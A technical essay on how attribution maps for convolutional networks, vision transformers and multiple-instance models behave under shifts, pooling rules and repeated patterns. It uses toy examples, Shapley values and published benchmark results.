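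Max pooling over small windows inside a network has the same problem. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, splits the pooling into two steps: taking the maximum in every window, and then keeping every second result. For the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and windows of two, this gives 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift by one place, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Only the second step breaks equivariance, so Zhang blurs the signal between the two steps. The results are then 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer but still not equal. In ResNet50, the blur added up to 2.1 percentage points to the share of images that received the same label under two different shifts, and it slightly improved accuracy.

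Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, remove the problem for whole-pixel shifts by choosing which results to keep based on the signal. On the ring, this means keeping either the windows with odd starts or those with even starts, whichever respond more strongly. Both runs then give an output of 1. Ordinary networks still lack this correction. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) finds that global average pooling makes VGG networks much less sensitive to shifts, but that their accuracy still peaks at shifts that are multiples of the pooling stride.

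### Borders and flattening

A filter centred on an edge pixel needs values from outside the picture, and most networks fill these in with zeros. With this zero padding, the output can depend on where a pattern is, even after global pooling. For example, suppose a filter on a row of twelve positions copies the value to its right, $h_p = x_{p+1}$. A single 1 at position 12 gives $h_{11}=1$, so the maximum is 1. A single 1 at position 1 would be copied only to $h_0$, which does not exist, so the maximum is 0. If the positions formed a ring, $h_{12}$ would equal $x_1$ and both maxima would be 1.

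Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that training finds such filters. A network with one 5-by-5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling learned to tell with perfect accuracy whether an image patch was in the top left or the bottom right corner. Stacking layers extends the effect farther from the image's edges. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart behind a black border 128 pixels wide, and every pixel of a standard 224-by-224 photograph is within 112 pixels of an edge. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains that position information survives pooling because the network encodes it by which channels respond, and pooling keeps the channels separate.

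In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that uneven padding in some networks can also create blind spots where a detector overlooks small objects. An occlusion map of the detector's score would be weak around such an object, and a reader who can see the object might mistake the detector's failure for a fault in the map.

Flattening the feature map instead of pooling it removes the invariance more directly, because the fully connected layer that follows has a separate weight for each position. On the ring, the output becomes $\sum_p v_p h_p(x)$, so a run centred on position 4 scores $v_4$ and one centred on position 5 scores $v_5$. Training on shifted copies of the data (data augmentation) pushes these weights towards each other but rarely makes them exactly equal.

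### Patch grids and position embeddings

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. Its attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. Attention on its own is equivariant under any reordering of the tokens, but other components break this symmetry. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this module by module.

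Cutting out patches is a convolution with a stride equal to the patch size, so a shift by one pixel changes the content of every patch. A shift by exactly 16 pixels moves whole patches along the grid, but their tokens then receive different position embeddings, which are learned vectors that the network adds to the token at each place on the grid. Some variants also restrict attention to fixed windows of neighbouring tokens, and a shift moves tokens from one window to another.

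In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) measured how much this matters on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used small and very small ("nano") versions of XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers. They compared the standard networks with ones that use Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive sampling, and with their own "alias-free" design, which filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution and drops the position embedding.

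| Network | Accuracy (%) | Same label after a whole-pixel shift (%) | Same label after a half-pixel shift (%) | Accuracy at the worst whole-pixel shift, up to 6 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, standard | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 50.9 |
| Nano, adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.9 |
| Small, standard | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 |
| Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 |
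| Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 |

The standard nano network changes its label for about one image in six after a random shift that wraps around the edges. Near-invariance is possible with almost no loss of accuracy, but training takes much longer. The small alias-free network took 487 hours to train, and the standard one took 69. When shifts instead pushed part of the picture out of view, as a moving camera would, the alias-free network was still the most robust of those tested, and a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy.

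### Nearly invariant outputs, less equivariant maps

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested explanations of networks that are only approximately invariant. For the heartbeats and the clothing images, they replaced global pooling with flattening and trained each network twice, once with randomly shifted copies of the data (the Augmented-CNN) and once without (the Standard-CNN). In the heartbeat network, the layer after flattening has separate weights for 23 time positions in each of 128 channels. The network's three max-pooling steps, each of which halves the number of positions, are a second source of shift variance. The Augmented-CNN's outputs stayed almost invariant, but its attribution maps became substantially less equivariant.

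The two image networks left out of the earlier tests showed the same pattern. Both are E(2)-WideResNets, convolutional networks designed to be nearly invariant under rotations and reflections. The tests used quarter turns and reflections. During training, the networks' outputs remained almost invariant while their gradients lost equivariance. On photographs from a different collection, the network trained on STL-10 had average equivariance scores of 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.85 for DeepLift and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP. Two methods that use the loss to find influential training examples still scored 0.99 for invariance. In five examples that Crabbé and van der Schaar chose to illustrate the failure, DeepLift scored between 0.66 and 0.72, although the predictions had barely changed.

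These figures cover only gradient-based methods, because perturbation methods need one run per pixel, which was too much computation for the WideResNets. The measure of the model's own invariance is also lenient. It is the cosine similarity between the two lists of class probabilities, which is still 0.995 out of a maximum of 1 when a two-class model's probabilities move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.90 and 0.10.

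### A bound for perturbations but not for gradients

Suppose that a symmetry $g$ changes the output by at most $d$, so that $|f(gx)-f(x)|\le d$ for every input $x$. As before, let $g$ only rearrange locations and leave the baseline unchanged. Then $r_i(gx)=g\,r_{\pi(i)}(x)$ still holds, because that step of the proof never used the model. Writing $y=r_{\pi(i)}(x)$ for the altered input, we get

$$e_i(gx)-e_{\pi(i)}(x)=\big[f(gx)-f(x)\big]-\big[f(gy)-f(y)\big].$$

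Each bracket lies between $-d$ and $d$, so the effect of a location changes by at most $2d$ when the input moves. When $d=0$, the bound reduces to the exact theorem. The same bound holds for Shapley values, which are averages of such differences.

The condition has to hold for the altered input $y$ as well as for $x$. In the toy model with a stride of 2, exactly one window fits inside a run of four ones wherever the run is, so the output is 1 for all twelve shifts. With ones at 3 to 6, that window is 3–5 and the map is 1 at positions 3, 4 and 5. With ones at 4 to 7, the window is 5–7 and the map is 1 at 5, 6 and 7, whereas equivariance requires 4, 5 and 6. The equivariance score is 0.83, although the output never changes. Removing an end of the run leaves three ones, and the model is not invariant for runs of three.

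Trained networks could easily behave in the same way. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks trained with data augmentation learn invariance only for images similar to the training images, and a photograph with a grey square on it may not be similar enough. A value of $d$ measured on ordinary test images may therefore be too small to use in the bound.

Gradients have no such bound, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. Add a small ripple to the original toy model with max pooling and a stride of 1:

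$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)+0.001\,\sin\big(10{,}000\,(x_1-x_2)\big).$$

The ripple never exceeds 0.001 in size, so a shift changes the output by at most 0.002 and any single-location effect by at most 0.004. But its slope can reach 10. For signal A, with ones at 3, 4 and 5, the gradient is 1 at those positions, 10 at position 1 and −10 at position 2. If the signal moves two places, the 10 and the −10 stay at positions 1 and 2, and the cosine similarity between the new gradient and the one equivariance requires is 0.015.

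Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a path, but the averaging does not always smooth out the ripple. With ones at positions 1, 2 and 3 and an all-zero baseline, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together along the whole path, so the sine stays at zero and its slope stays at its maximum. Position 1 gets a score of about 10.3 and position 2 about −9.7, instead of 1/3 each. The scores still add up to the correct total, but the total does not determine the individual scores. A ripple this regular is artificial, but it shows how the WideResNets could keep their outputs nearly invariant while their gradients changed.

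The bound can also be too loose to help. If shifts change a probability by up to 0.01, then $2d$ is 0.02. Suppose the object covers a quarter of a 224-by-224 photograph, and the effects of its 12,544 pixels add up to 0.9. The average effect is then about 0.00007, nearly 300 times smaller than the bound. A single-pixel map of a slightly non-invariant network could therefore change completely when the picture moves and still satisfy the bound. Covering a larger patch usually has a larger effect, but the bound stays at $2d$.

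### How DAVE separates and averages the gradient

DAVE, the method for vision transformers that Wróbel and colleagues published in February 2026, addresses both unstable slopes and patch grids. It starts from the observation that every layer of such a network can be written as

$$F(X)=L(X)\,X+B,$$

where $B$ is a constant and $L(X)$ is a linear operation that itself depends on the input. In an attention layer, for example, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

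$$DF=L(X)+\big(DL(X)\big)X.$$

The first part, which Wróbel and colleagues call the effective transformation, describes how the layer combines its inputs when the attention weights are held fixed. The second, the operator variation, describes how the weights would change. DAVE keeps the first part and discards the second in every layer.

A function of one variable shows why this helps. Let $F(x)=x\,\varphi(x)$ with $\varphi(x)=1+0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$. The derivative of $F$ is $\varphi(x)+10x\cos(10{,}000x)$. The first term stays within 0.001 of 1, while the second swings between about −10 and 10 near $x=1$.

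Multiplying the effective transformations of all layers gives one weight per pixel value, $W(x)$. In practice this takes a single forward and backward pass, with the gradient blocked wherever it would flow through $L$. DAVE then computes these weights for 50 altered copies of the image. Each copy receives some random noise, a mirror flip half of the time, a rotation of up to 20 degrees, and a wrapped shift of up to a tenth of the image's width and height. The method moves the weights back, averages them and multiplies by the original pixel values:

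$$\mathrm{DAVE}(x)=x\odot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t^{-1}\,W\big(\tau_t(x+\epsilon_t)\big).$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the movement, $\epsilon_t$ the noise and $T$ the number of copies. The movements partly cancel the grid marks, and the noise partly cancels fine fluctuations unrelated to the grid.

In one test, Wróbel and colleagues placed four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell in the correct quarter. An even spread would score 25%. DAVE scored between 51.3% and 65.8% on four transformers, 1.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the best competing method. A second test measured the share of attribution inside a box drawn around the object. DAVE scored highest on three of the four networks and was 2.2 points behind the best method on the other. When they deleted pixels from least to most important, the predicted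 probability fell more slowly than with earlier methods. They did not report an equivariance score, so the evidence for improved consistency comes only from the method's design and example pictures.

Discarding the operator variation leaves out effects such as a network shifting its attention to the ball when a dog's face is covered. DAVE recovers some of this variation by averaging over altered copies of the image, but its map describes how the network weighted the pixels it was given rather than what would happen without them.

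### Can averaging hide a real sensitivity to position?

Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns they suppress contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because the patterns look much the same for every image and so reveal little about any one prediction. This is reasonable if the prediction would be the same wherever the object stood on the grid. In Michaeli and Soudry's tests, however, the worst shift of up to six pixels cut the standard nano network's accuracy from 70.4% to 50.9%. For many of those images, the object's position on the grid is therefore part of the reason for the prediction.

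Averaging maps over shifts can hide whether the model detects a run. The toy model with a stride of 2 detects a run at positions 3–5 but misses a run at 4–6. If we compute the map for all twelve shifts of either run, move each map back and average them, the result is the same for both runs, with 0.5 at each of the three ones.

For single-location perturbation, we can say exactly what the averaged map describes. With a baseline that the shifts leave unchanged, it is the ordinary map of another model,

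$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}f(gx),$$

which runs the network on every shifted copy and averages the outputs. This model is invariant, and it gives both runs a score of 0.5. If someone deploys the network in this way, the averaged map is the right one. If the network sees each image only once, the map explains a model that nobody is using.

DAVE averages over a limited range of movements and uses a different measure of importance, so this identity does not apply to it exactly, but the same concern does. Wróbel and colleagues chose the range of rotations after checking that the predicted probabilities changed little within it. They published no matching check for shifts, although a patch grid is known to disrupt invariance to them. Recording the model's output for each of the 50 copies would take almost no extra computation, since DAVE already runs the network on them. If the outputs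 agree, the averaged map is a fair summary. If they vary widely, the user should see that variation and the map for the image in its original position alongside the averaged map.

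## Repeated patterns and the effect of removing one

A map can shift exactly as the input shifts and still be zero everywhere. Signal B has two runs of three ones, at positions 3 to 5 and 9 to 11. With max pooling, setting any single one to 0 does not change the output, because the other run still produces a response of 1. The remaining six positions are already 0, so setting them to 0 changes nothing. All twelve single-location effects are therefore zero. A ring with no ones has the same map, although the model outputs 0 for it.

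The calculation is correct in both cases. A detector with shared weights finds every copy of a pattern, and the pooling step determines how much the output depends on any one copy.

### What each pooling rule reveals

Suppose a detector has nonnegative responses $r_1,\dots,r_n$ at $n$ locations, and that removing the copy of the pattern at location $k$ sets $r_k$ to zero without changing the other responses. This is realistic if the copies are far enough apart and the baseline does not resemble the pattern.

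With max pooling, removing the strongest copy lowers the output to the second-largest response, so its effect is the difference between the two responses. Removing any other copy leaves the output unchanged. If two copies have responses of 0.9 and 0.8, the map assigns 0.1 to the stronger one and zero to the weaker one. Two objects in a photograph rarely produce exactly equal responses, so the map is more likely to show one of them faintly than to be blank.

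With sum pooling, the effect of removing one copy is the full response $r_k$, however many other copies there are. Mean pooling divides every effect by the number of locations, so their ratios stay the same.

Noisy-or pooling treats each response as the probability of a detection and computes the probability of at least one, as if the detections were independent:

$$f=1-\prod_i(1-r_i),\qquad e_k=r_k\prod_{i\neq k}(1-r_i).$$

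Two detections of 0.9 give 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Removing one lowers the output only to 0.90, so its effect is 0.09, a tenth of the 0.9 it would have alone. With a third copy, the effect of removing any one falls to 0.009.

Attention pooling is a weighted average whose weights depend on the input. In the usual form, which Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, describe for microscope slides, the network computes a relevance score $z_i$ for each patch and turns these scores into weights $\alpha_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which add up to 1. If the final classifier is linear, the output is $f=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the output for patch $i$ alone. Dropping patch $k$ increases all the other weights by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha_k)$, and a little algebra gives

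$$e_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,(v_k-f).$$

The effect depends on how far the patch's score lies above the current output. If several patches carry the same strong evidence, the output is already close to $v_k$, and dropping one of them changes little because its weight shifts to the others. The same formula, with equal weights, applies when an item is dropped from a plain average instead of being replaced with a baseline. Replacing a patch in an attention model gives a different result, because the baseline patch stays in the input and receives some weight.

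The table compares the rules for copies with a response of 0.9. The mean is over twelve locations. For attention pooling, each copy has four times the weight of the whole background, and the background scores 0.

| Pooling | Output with one copy | Effect of removing it | Output with two copies | Effect of removing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
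| Mean | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Noisy-or | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Attention | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

With attention pooling and two copies present, removing the background raises the output from 0.80 to 0.90, so the background has an effect of −0.1. This effect is larger in magnitude than that of either copy, although the background contains no evidence against the class and only dilutes the average.

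Some designers want the removal of one repeated pattern to have no effect. *Interpretable and Interactive Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Dental Caries Classification* (2021) pools patches of dental X-rays with learned weights and a constant, $K_{min}$, which sets how much total weight a full detection needs. According to the paper, if the remaining weights add up to less than $K_{min}$, removing patch $i$ lowers the output by its weight times its local prediction, divided by $K_{min}$. Otherwise, removing it changes nothing. With $K_{min}=1$, removing one of two patches that show caries should therefore leave the output unchanged. This is sensible for a diagnosis, since a patient with one decayed tooth still has caries. However, removing a patch from a weighted average leaves the average exactly unchanged only if the patch's prediction equals that average.

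Classifiers usually convert the pooled score into a probability, so removing one of several copies can have little effect even with sum pooling, which looks safe in the table. Suppose each copy adds 5 to a score that starts at −2.5, and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability. One copy gives 0.92 and two give 0.999. Removing the only copy lowers the probability by 0.85, while removing one of two lowers it by 0.08. Recording the score before the sigmoid avoids this problem for sum and mean pooling, but not for max pooling, which has already discarded the second copy.

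### Undercounting across copies and overcounting within one

Max and noisy-or pooling have diminishing returns: the more copies are already present, the less another one adds. Li and Su prove this for noisy-or, where a new copy $i$ adds $r_i \prod_j (1-r_j)$, with the product taken over the copies $j$ already present. If the copies are added one at a time to a blank input with an output of 0, their contributions sum to the final output. A copy's single-location effect is its contribution when all the others are present, which is the smallest contribution it can make. The single-location effects therefore sum to at most the final output, and usually to less.

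Within a pattern, returns increase as locations are added. In signal A, only the last location added changes the output. The effect of removing a single location is therefore the largest contribution that location can make, so the effects add up to at least the output. This is why signal A's effects summed to 3 for an output of 1. With sum pooling, signal B has an output of 2 and six effects of 1. Sum pooling thus prevents undercounting across copies but not overcounting within each copy.

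Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which introduced DeepLift, illustrate the first problem with a network of two inputs:

$$y=1-\max(0,\ 1-i_1-i_2).$$

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero. This is called saturation. DeepLIFT compares every unit with its value on a reference input. If the reference inputs are both 0, its basic rule gives each input a score of 1/2.

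Their other example, $\min(i_1,i_2)$, needs both inputs, like the ones in signal A. If both inputs are 1, removing either lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the effects add up to 2. When the inputs differ, DeepLift's basic rule gives all the credit to the smaller one, even though the larger one also matters. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to the Shapley values.

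How much a detector overcounts depends on its threshold. If the toy model's bias were 0 instead of −2, max pooling would give the largest number of ones in any window of three. Signal A would score 3, and removing any one of its ones would lower the score to 2. Each removal would therefore have an effect of 1, and the three effects would add up to exactly the output.

A model of DNA folding behaves more like this gentler detector. In *Interpreting the CTCF-mediated sequence grammar of genome folding with AkitaV2*, Smaruj, Kamulegeya and colleagues (2025) studied a convolutional network that reads 1.3 million letters of DNA and predicts which parts of the molecule touch. Much of the folding depends on the protein CTCF, which binds to sites about 20 letters long. They found that mutating two letters within a site has roughly the same effect as the two single mutations added together. A single-letter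 map of such a site should therefore overcount much less than the map of signal A. Results for pairs aren't enough to confirm this, however, because the effects of all the letters could still add up to more than the site's total effect.

Smaruj and colleagues also worried that a nearby boundary in the folded DNA could mask the loss of a CTCF site, so they scored each site both by scrambling it in place and by inserting it into shuffled DNA with almost no folding features. The two scores had a correlation above 0.91 across 7,560 sites, which suggests that masking was mild. But the team had already excluded sites within 60 letters of another site, where redundancy would be most likely. In artificial clusters, the predicted strength depended on the number of sites, so the model does not simply take a maximum over them.

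Experiments in living cells show that strong overcounting is also realistic. Lalanne, Li and colleagues (2026, *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers*) cut five enhancers (stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity) into about 10,000 fragments of 40 to 300 letters. In some regions, a long fragment had 7.2 to 15.3 times the summed activity of the two shorter fragments that covered it. Mutating certain protein-binding sites lowered the activity, yet no 40-letter fragment containing one of these sites was very active by itself. A model that accurately predicts the activity of such enhancers has to learn that several parts are needed together, so its single-letter maps will tend to count the same activity several times.

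### Shapley values for repeated evidence

Shapley values correct both totals. With max pooling, all six ones in signal B contribute to the output in the same way, so they have the same Shapley value. The zeros have a value of 0, and the values must add up to 1, so each of the ones gets 1/6. In general, if a pattern has $m$ necessary positions and appears $k$ times, each of those positions gets $1/(km)$. With sum pooling, the two runs contribute independently, so each of the ones gets 1/3, as in signal A.

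Unequal copies also receive sensible scores. Suppose two copies have responses of 0.9 and 0.8, and each copy is one player. If the stronger copy is added first, it adds 0.9 and the weaker one adds nothing. If the weaker copy is added first, it adds 0.8 and the stronger one adds 0.1. The average is 0.5 for the stronger copy and 0.4 for the weaker one, compared with single-location effects of 0.1 and 0.

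With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients also gives each 1 in signal B a score of 1/6 if the software splits the gradient between tied maxima. If the software instead sends the whole gradient to the tied maximum with the lowest index, every 1 in the second run gets a score of zero.

The main objection to Shapley values here is that dividing the credit hides that each copy is enough on its own. Another shift-invariant model might have a filter that responds only to two runs of three ones directly opposite each other on the ring. This model needs all six ones in signal B, so they again get 1/6 of the credit each. A reader therefore can't tell from the Shapley map whether the model would keep its output after losing a whole run or lose it after a single change.

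The single-location map distinguishes the two models because its effects are 0 for the model that needs only one of the runs and 1 for the model that needs both. If a location has a clearly positive Shapley value but no single-location effect, another part of the input can substitute for it. Showing both the single-location map and the Shapley map therefore makes sense when repeated patterns are likely.

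Division also makes strong evidence look weak. On a longer ring with ten runs, each one would get only 1/30, even though the evidence for the pattern is stronger than before. On a heat map, the runs might fade into the background, and a report limited to a few features would have to include some copies and omit the rest.

Even with sampling, this method takes many runs. For signal B, each one is decisive in only a sixth of the orders of arrival. Sampling 100 orders takes about 1,200 runs and gives a standard error of about 0.04 for a value of 0.17. For an image divided into 1,000 regions, the same number of orders would take about 100,000 runs.

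### Searching an image in quarters

In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) reduce this computation by assuming that an image is positive exactly when at least one of its parts is positive. A blood smear, for example, shows an infection if it contains at least one infected cell. Under this assumption, the method can skip a region with no positive part, along with everything inside it.

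The h-Shap method divides the image into quarters and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 runs of the network. It discards the quarters whose value is zero, or below a chosen threshold, and divides each of the others in the same way, with everything outside it at the baseline. The search stops at a minimum region size. If two quarters each contain an infected cell, each is added before the other in half of all orders and gets a value of 1/2. Removing the quarters one at a time would instead give both an effect of zero, and the search would discard them.

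h-Shap gives all the relevant regions equal scores that add up to 1. Under the assumption, these are the exact Shapley values, because $k$ equally sufficient regions each get $1/k$. h-Shap runs the network at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ times for $n$ regions. For an image with 1,024 regions, two of them relevant, that is at most 160 runs. Removing every region once would take 1,024 runs, and computing the Shapley values directly would take $2^{1024}$.

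Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on synthetic images of coloured shapes, using a network that had learned to predict with more than 99% accuracy whether an image contained a cross. They compared h-Shap's maps with the true positions of the crosses in 300 images with one cross and 300 with six. The accuracy of h-Shap did not depend on the number of crosses. Across the synthetic images, blood smears and traffic scenes, it was more accurate than the other Shapley-based methods and ran 10 to 100 times faster. They did not test removing one region at a time, so their comparison does not directly measure how much redundancy reduces the accuracy of that simpler method.

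The assumption fails when the regions become smaller than the pattern. In the malaria images, squares of 5 by 5 pixels were too small for the network to recognise a piece of a cell, and the map broke down. To see why, suppose h-Shap divides the ring into halves instead of quarters. For signal A, positions 1 to 6 contain the whole run and get all the credit. The next split, into 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, cuts the run. The two parts produce a response only together, so each gets half the credit and the search continues in both. Within each part, every subset gives an output of 0 when everything else is at the baseline, so the search ends without marking anything.

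A run that straddles the first split causes the same problem even with larger regions. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid and averaging the results. The minimum size is harder to choose when the pattern's size is unknown, but they note that trying several progressively smaller sizes makes the breakdown easy to spot.

### Adding one instance or removing one

Multiple-instance learning offers a cleaner test than photographs. The input is a bag of items, called instances, and only the bag has a label. For example, a pathology slide might be a bag of thousands of small patches with the single label "tumour". The network applies the same weights to every instance and then pools the results. Because bags can have different sizes, an experimenter can remove an instance without choosing a baseline to replace it.

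Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, compared several ways to score the instances in a bag. "Single" runs the model on each instance alone and records the output. "One Removed" drops the instance from the full bag and records the change in output, as a single-location map does. "Combined" averages the two. They warned that One Removed can miss a key instance when others support the same class.

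If every copy of a pattern is a separate instance with a response of 1, max pooling gives these scores:

| Score per copy | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One Removed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

For two copies, Combined equals the Shapley value, because each copy can only be added first or last. But all three of Early and colleagues' scores require an instance to contain the whole pattern. If the instances were the individual positions of signal B, each would produce no output alone, and removing it would change nothing, so even Combined would be zero at every position. Only bags of intermediate size would show that these positions matter.

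Early and colleagues measured how well each score ranked the instances that truly supported a class. Their measure gives most weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The first two rows below are averages over four kinds of network, and the last row is for a network with mean pooling.

| Data | Share of key instances | Single | One Removed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
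| Colon tissue | 27% | 0.823 | 0.724 | 0.827 |
| Photographs of objects | 15% | 0.793 | 0.782 | 0.805 |
| Bags of handwritten digits | 8% | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.775 |

The colon images had 264 patches on average, roughly 70 of them key instances, so removing one left many others. One Removed did worst on these images, as expected with this redundancy, but not for every network. For a graph network, One Removed scored 0.815 and Single scored 0.786. The comparison also uses tissue labels rather than a record of what the networks used, and the networks classified only about 80% of the images correctly.

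One Removed did better on the digits because each digit's meaning depended on the others in the bag. One class required an 8 without a 9, so a 9 was evidence against that class. One Removed can detect this because removing the 9 raises the class's score. Single can't represent it because its scores are never negative.

Early and colleagues also proposed MILLI, which runs the model on many random subsets of the bag and fits a linear model to the outputs. The best subset sizes fit the same explanation. They averaged 2 patches for the colon images, which isolates each patch from its substitutes, and 16 of about 30 digits for the digit bags, where combinations mattered. MILLI scored 0.942 on the digits across all networks, but its 0.786 on the colon images was below that of the much simpler Single.

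Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, moved to slides with 10,454 patches on average. Single was the only perturbation method that was computationally feasible for them. One Removed needs the same number of runs, but each run processes nearly the whole slide. They compared Single with attention weights, gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs.

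In their tests, Single, which adds one instance to an empty bag, separated supporting from opposing digits well when each digit had a fixed meaning, scoring 0.89 and 0.91 for two kinds of network. It failed more often when the label depended on whether the bag contained two consecutive numbers, scoring 0.73 and 0.77, against 0.54 for random scores. In that task, a 3 matters only if the bag also contains a 2 or a 4, just as a lone 1 has no effect in the toy model. LRP did somewhat better on the same task, at 0.77 and 0.81.

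On one tumour slide, a transformer predicted almost no chance of a papillomavirus infection, yet every patch had a Single score between 0.95 and 0.97. Hense and colleagues saw this on various slides and concluded that a bag of one patch may be uninformative in such a task. Single still worked well for simpler problems. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark on ten slide datasets, found that Single, LRP and Integrated Gradients consistently described the models better than attention weights or plain gradients. The perturbation method that did well, Single, gives the model one patch alone. The benchmark did not test removing one patch from a full slide.

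Li and Su measured how often a slide contains interchangeable evidence. They searched breast-tissue slides for sets of eight patches that could replace the whole slide without changing the predicted class or lowering its probability by more than 0.05. After finding one set, they looked for another with no patches in common. About 73% of the slides had at least two such sets, and 50% had at least three. With randomly chosen patches, fewer than 1% had two, so the choice of patches mattered. Removing one patch from a slide with two such sets is unlikely to reveal much.

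Removing many patches may not reveal much either. In *GCE-MIL*'s tests over nine datasets and nine networks, removing the patches with the highest attention weights changed the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by only 0.033. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) reports that deleting the 256 highest-ranked patches lowered a transformer's probability for the correct lung-cancer class by 0.001. With a better ranking, the drop was 0.046, so redundancy was not the only reason the first drop was so small.

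### Testing pairs and groups

To test for redundancy directly, we can remove two parts separately and then together. Write $f_{-i}$ for the output without part $i$ and $f_{-ij}$ for the output without both. The pairwise interaction is

$$I_{ij}=f-f_{-i}-f_{-j}+f_{-ij}.$$

For positions 3 and 4 in signal A, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the output of 1 requires both. For positions 3 and 9 in signal B with max pooling, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either run is enough on its own. With sum pooling, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the runs contribute independently. A negative interaction thus indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates that the parts work together.

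With max pooling, positions 3 and 4 in signal B have an interaction of 0, since removing both breaks only one run. Each of the nine pairs with one position in each run has an interaction of −1. The pairwise scores therefore identify the two runs, even though the single-location map was blank.

Removing every pair of positions takes 66 more forward passes for the twelve positions, but 523,776 more for 1,024 regions. It also fails when the signal contains three or more runs, because removing any two positions leaves at least one run intact, so every interaction is zero. If we know the runs, we can avoid this problem by adding them to a blank ring. For any two runs, the output is 1 with both present, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 however many other runs the signal contains. Game theorists call this interaction the Harsanyi dividend of the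 pair.

In *Symb-xMIL*, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) test whole groups of instances. In one experiment, a network learned to label a bag of digits positive if it contained a 4 or a 7. The researchers sorted the digits into 4s, 7s and all the rest, and ran the network on different combinations of these groups. Removing all the 4s together prevents a second 4 from masking the loss of the first. They then correlated the outputs with the predictions of each of 39 logical rules. The rule "4 or 7" had an average correlation of 0.992, while the next best rule had 0.675 and "4 and 7" had 0.283. When the true rule was "4 and 7", the method also identified it, with a correlation of 0.951.

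An earlier version of the approach compared the rules with Harsanyi dividends and did not rank the correct rule first in either case. Luo and colleagues argue that rules and dividends are not directly comparable. A perfect "or" model outputs 1 for the 4s alone, for the 7s alone and for both together, but the corresponding dividends are 1, 1 and −1, so even this model's dividends would not match its rule. Their method avoids the mismatch by comparing the rule with the model's outputs, but someone first has to sort the instances into meaningful groups.

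## Interchangeable parts and lists of the most important features

People often shorten an attribution map to a list, such as the ten most important bonds in a molecule. The list has to leave parts out, even if they score exactly the same as parts it includes. Symmetric inputs produce such ties, and improving the scores cannot remove them.

Signal B has ones at positions 3 to 5 and 9 to 11, and a shift by six places leaves it unchanged. An equivariant map must therefore give equal scores to positions 3 and 9, to 4 and 10, and to 5 and 11. With max pooling, all six ones have a Shapley value of 1/6, so a list of the top three positions leaves out three that score equally high. Software that breaks ties by taking the earliest positions in the array returns 3, 4 and 5, but it would return the other run if the ring were numbered from the opposite side.

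The general rule, which physicists call Curie's principle, is that an asymmetry in an effect must already exist in its causes. *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) proves that it holds for equivariant networks. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, give the example of the energy curve $x^4-2x^2+1$, which is lowest at −1 and 1. A network that is equivariant under reflection can return neither point, because reflection swaps them. It would return their average, 0, which is a local peak. A function that returns both points as a set keeps the symmetry.

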